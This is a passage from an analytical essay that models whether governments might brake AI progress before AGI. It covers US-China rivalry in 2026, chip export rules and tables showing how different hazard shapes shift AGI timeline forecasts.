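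AI progress might accelerate first in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Voters could then see little change in their own work while AI research sped up.

Cunningham and colleagues also think politics could stop an acceleration "in its tracks". They cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Such opposition would matter much less if faster progress came mostly from better algorithms running on existing chips.

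### Rivalry with China in 2026

A government that can still stop its own companies may choose not to because it fears a rival. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

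On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

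Bessent then announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military decision that used AI. But VOA found no mention of this in the written statements from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

The two governments announced nothing that limits the training of more capable models. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

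This is good evidence that the two countries can discuss accidents and weapons while they continue to race, but weaker evidence about what they would do after a disaster that frightened both. The incident channel could help then, and comparing test methods is a small step towards the information sharing that Barnett recommends. A joint brake would need much more, since each country would have to let the other check its data centres. In 2026 the two governments had not announced such an agreement for AI, but one is possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their mistrust.

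Even the strictest American brake would be weak if China did not join. Amodei says American companies rarely lead by more than 6 to 12 months. With a lead of that size, a five-year halt in the United States alone would be only 10–20% effective. The halt would be more effective if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances.

Rivalry could also make a later joint brake harder to enforce. Barnett prefers that companies rent chips in large data centres, where inspectors could find them, but the new American rules make renting harder for Chinese companies. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors would have to track a second chip industry.

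### Combining chance and effectiveness

We can include Barnett's argument in the earlier model by keeping the model's 47% chance of a brake over five years and assuming that the effectiveness of a new brake falls evenly from 1 (stopping all progress) today to 0 at AGI. A brake introduced halfway to AGI would then have an effectiveness of 0.5.

The average brake is then 32% effective, well below the 50% halfway value, because the hazard rises with capability and most brakes begin late. Multiplying 47% by 32% gives 15%, so on average the brakes in this model stop as much progress as a 15% chance of a full stop would.

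A late brake also has less time to work. Suppose a brake lasts five years, or until AGI if that comes sooner:

- If it begins after one year, it is 80% effective and delays AGI by four years.
- If it begins after four years, it is 20% effective. The last year of progress takes 15 months, so the delay is only three months.

The second brake is a quarter as effective, but it causes a sixteenth of the delay.

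The straight line is an assumption, and effectiveness could instead drop suddenly. If brakes were 80% effective until someone released a dangerous model at c = 7, and 10% effective after that, they would be equivalent to a 20% chance of a full stop. More than half the chance of a brake would come after the release.

The line also describes what a determined government *could* stop, whereas the data centre restrictions of 2026 were about 0.5% effective. Governments may become more willing to use their power as they lose it. If the share they use rises evenly from none today to all of it at AGI, a brake is most effective halfway to AGI, when it is 25% effective, and braking over the whole period is equivalent to only a 7% chance of a full stop.

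### Three shapes and what they do to a forecast

The hazard may not keep rising until AGI. Three shapes cover the main possibilities:

- **Rising.** The hazard grows from 2% a year today to 40% just before AGI, as in the earlier model. This fits a world in which fear of AI outweighs everything else.
- **Falling.** The same curve runs backwards, from 40% today to 2%. This fits a world in which dependence and rivalry steadily win.
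- **Peaking before AGI.** The hazard rises from zero today to 25% a year at c = 6, then returns to zero at AGI. People react to the first serious harms, but later progress is too hidden, too fast or too valuable to stop.

If people react only to capability, all three give the same chance of a brake at any given speed. They differ in when the brake comes, and therefore in how effective it is. The table assumes the straight-line fall in effectiveness and expresses each result as the equivalent chance of a full stop.

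| Time until AGI without a brake | Chance of a brake | Rising | Peaking | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 72% | 26% | 39% | 57% |
| 5 years | 47% | 15% | 24% | 36% |
| 2 years | 22% | 7% | 11% | 17% |

Brakes have the largest effect on the slow path in every column. The falling shape has more than twice the effect of the rising one, because its brakes begin while governments can still enforce them.

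To see the effect on a whole forecast, suppose that without a brake, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2 and 10 years from now. As before, a brake lasts five years or until AGI arrives. The medians are rounded to the nearest half year.

| Hazard | AGI within 4 years | Median | AGI more than 12 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brakes | 25% | 6 years | 0% |
| Rising | 22% | 6.5 years | 4% |
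| Peaking | 20% | 7 years | 7% |
| Falling | 18% | 8 years | 17% |
| Any shape, if every brake is a full stop | 17% | 8.5 years | 25% |

The early part of the forecast changes least, because fast progress leaves little time for a brake to begin. The median moves by six months to two years. The late tail depends most on how the chance of a brake changes as AGI approaches, because a brake that begins early on a slow path can add several years. If brakes never weakened, that pattern would not affect the late tail.

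The falling shape changes the forecast most, but it is hard to reconcile with 2026. It implies a 40% yearly chance of a strong national brake now, when Congress has not passed even the milder AI bills. The other two shapes fit the present better and change the forecast much less.

A stronger reaction to fast progress would reduce the chance of early AGI more. In the earlier example with AGI either 2 or 10 years away, where every brake added five years, a speed sensitivity of p = 2 cut the chance of AGI within 3 years from 50% to 10%. With the rising hazard and weakening brakes, the chance falls only to 37%, because a brake that begins after the halfway point of the fast path can no longer delay AGI past the third year. So even if Leicht is right that rapid progress will provoke a fierce backlash, a forecaster should still keep most of the probability of early AGI.
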